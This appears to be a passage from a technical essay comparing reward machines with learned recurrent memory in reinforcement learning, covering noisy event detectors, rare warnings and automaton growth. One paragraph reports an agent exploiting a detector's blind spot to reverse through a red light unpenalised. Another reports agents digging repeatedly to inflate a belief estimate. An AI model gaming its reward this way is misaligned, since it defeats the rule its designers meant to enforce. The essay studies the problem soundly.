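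Their three test tasks take place in rooms joined by a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. In one, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. In another, a symbol shows the agent where to go, and in the third the agent has to find two keys and open two doors. Eating a cookie always earns 1, so a machine that only had to predict the reward in the cookie task would need a single state and would be useless as a memory. The search therefore looks for the machine that best predicts which events can happen next. For the cookie task, four states are enough: no cookie, a cookie somewhere, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

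Agents with learned machines reached the optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in the symbol task. Three kinds of LSTM agent made little progress in any of the three tasks, even though they also received the detector's output and the plots compare their best results with the median results of the agents with learned machines. But the shortest path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps, so these failures aren't evidence of a limit on memory length.

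*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison with unreliable detectors. In the main tests, the detector for the first required event (or for both coffee and mail) had a confidence of 100%, 90% or 80%.

| Task | LSTM agent | Agent that learns a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Take coffee to the office | never reliable | solved |
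| Take coffee and mail to the office | failed | solved |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | failed | solved, but less reliably at 80% |
| Touch red, green and blue balls in order | learned much more slowly | solved |
| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | solved, but more slowly | solved |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | no progress | solved |

Unlike the LSTM agents, the machine agents were trained with reward shaping. In the coffee task, the machine agent reached a similar final score without shaping, so shaping can't explain the gap there. Parac and colleagues didn't repeat this check against the LSTM on the other five tasks. Their worked example also gives the goal state a potential of 4, which breaks the zero-potential condition, although the extra reward favours the same goal in these tasks.

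Li and colleagues found that a recurrent PPO agent made little progress in three tasks where agents with a reward machine could succeed. But they list a truncation length of only four steps, so the recurrent agent had little chance to learn a long memory. These experiments are good evidence that a reward machine makes multi-stage tasks easier to learn, but they don't vary how long ago the relevant event happened or include a transformer that can see the whole episode.

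### A flag preserves mistakes

If the detector misses a light that is on for a single step, the flag stays down for the rest of the episode. A false alarm raises the flag for the rest of the episode. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the flag would be up by the end of 39% of ordinary 500-step episodes. Real warnings occur in 0.1% of episodes, so only about 1 raised flag in 400 would be genuine. Shutting the valve makes sense only if the probability of a warning is above 1 in 11, so the best policy would ignore the flag. The flag would be useful only if the detector averaged less than about one false alarm per 50,000 steps.

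An agent can also learn to exploit a detector's errors. In one task from Li and colleagues, the agent drives to collect a package and gets a delayed penalty if it runs a red light, but it can't see the light while reversing. One version of the agent updated its machine with whichever outcome was most likely. Because the light was probably not red, the guess was always "no violation", and the agent learned to reverse through the junction.

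Keeping a probability for each machine state fixed that problem but caused another. In a mining task, the agent gives one square a 30% chance of containing gold. Its estimate rises to 51% after two digs there and to $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs, although repeated digs provide no new information. The agent learned to dig repeatedly in one spot and then leave. In a cleaning task, the agent waited outside the kitchen until it was almost certain that the chores were done. Parac and colleagues use the same kind of update, and in their example three looks at one square raise the estimate from 0.65 to 0.96, but they saw little harm in practice.

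In the three tasks with neural networks, the most accurate method of Li and colleagues used a recurrent network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history. It did nearly as well as an agent that knew the true events. This method still relies on learned memory, but the memory is easier to train because the training data give the correct state at every step. A network that misses the red light gets an error immediately instead of at step 500. The data came from 2,000 labelled episodes per task. If a warning appeared once per 1,000 episodes, the data would include two warnings on average, with a 14% chance of none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare transitions could make the method fail.

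### Naming, growth and rare events

Even when the reward machine is learned, someone must first name the events it can track. The search in *Learning Reward Machines* considers only which named events can follow which. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden force pushes the agent down until it presses a button. Pressing the button changes how likely the agent is to reach its goal but not whether it can, so the learned machine may not record the press. General-purpose models do make event detectors easier to build. In the driving task, GPT-4o recognised events from a written description nearly as well as a detector trained for the purpose.

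Automata can also grow quickly. The cleaning task's machine has nine states for three chores, one for each of the eight combinations and one for the end. Twenty independent warnings would have more than a million combinations. A neural network policy could easily take 20 separate flags as input, but counterfactual experiences would become impractical because they require one update per machine state. A finite automaton also cannot keep an unlimited count.

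Rare events are the hardest problem for learned reward machines. The search in *Learning Reward Machines* starts from 200,000 random steps, which is 400 episodes of the valve task, and there would be a 67% chance that none contained a warning. The program can revise the machine later, but only after the agent has encountered a warning. Parac and colleagues' method can also treat a real warning as noise. It penalizes both complex machines and unexplained episodes, and in one example it ignores a valid route to the goal because adding a rule would carry a penalty of 6, while ignoring the route carries a penalty of only 5. The method gives more weight to rare outcomes, which helps if every failure involves a warning, but not if only a small share of many failures do. Noise makes the problem worse. With 80% detection confidence, the agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, worse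 at four and very badly at five, because episodes without detection errors became too rare.

Another approach is to learn the machine from the behaviour of an agent that already follows the rule, as *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) does without observing rewards or machine states. That behaviour still has to show what the agent does after a warning. For a known safety rule, writing the machine by hand is simpler and requires no examples. Supplying the machine can also speed up learning, as in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), where it further reduced the experience that an already efficient algorithm needed.

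### Where learned memory is still better

A learned memory can store information that nobody specified in advance, including quantities as well as events. A robot that estimates its velocity from past positions needs a continuously varying number rather than a handful of states, and an agent in Memory Maze needs a map. An automaton would need about $8 \times 10^{67}$ states to remember the order of a shuffled deck of cards, one for each possible order. Learned memory can also combine many weak clues about an event that no detector can recognise from one observation, which is why a recurrent network was the best estimator of the machine's state.

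Designers can combine an explicit memory state with a recurrent network. In Li and colleagues' neural-network experiments, the policies had a recurrent layer for processing observations and also received an estimate of the machine's state. With this design, the rule about the valve can have its own flag, while the network learns to remember whatever else the task requires.
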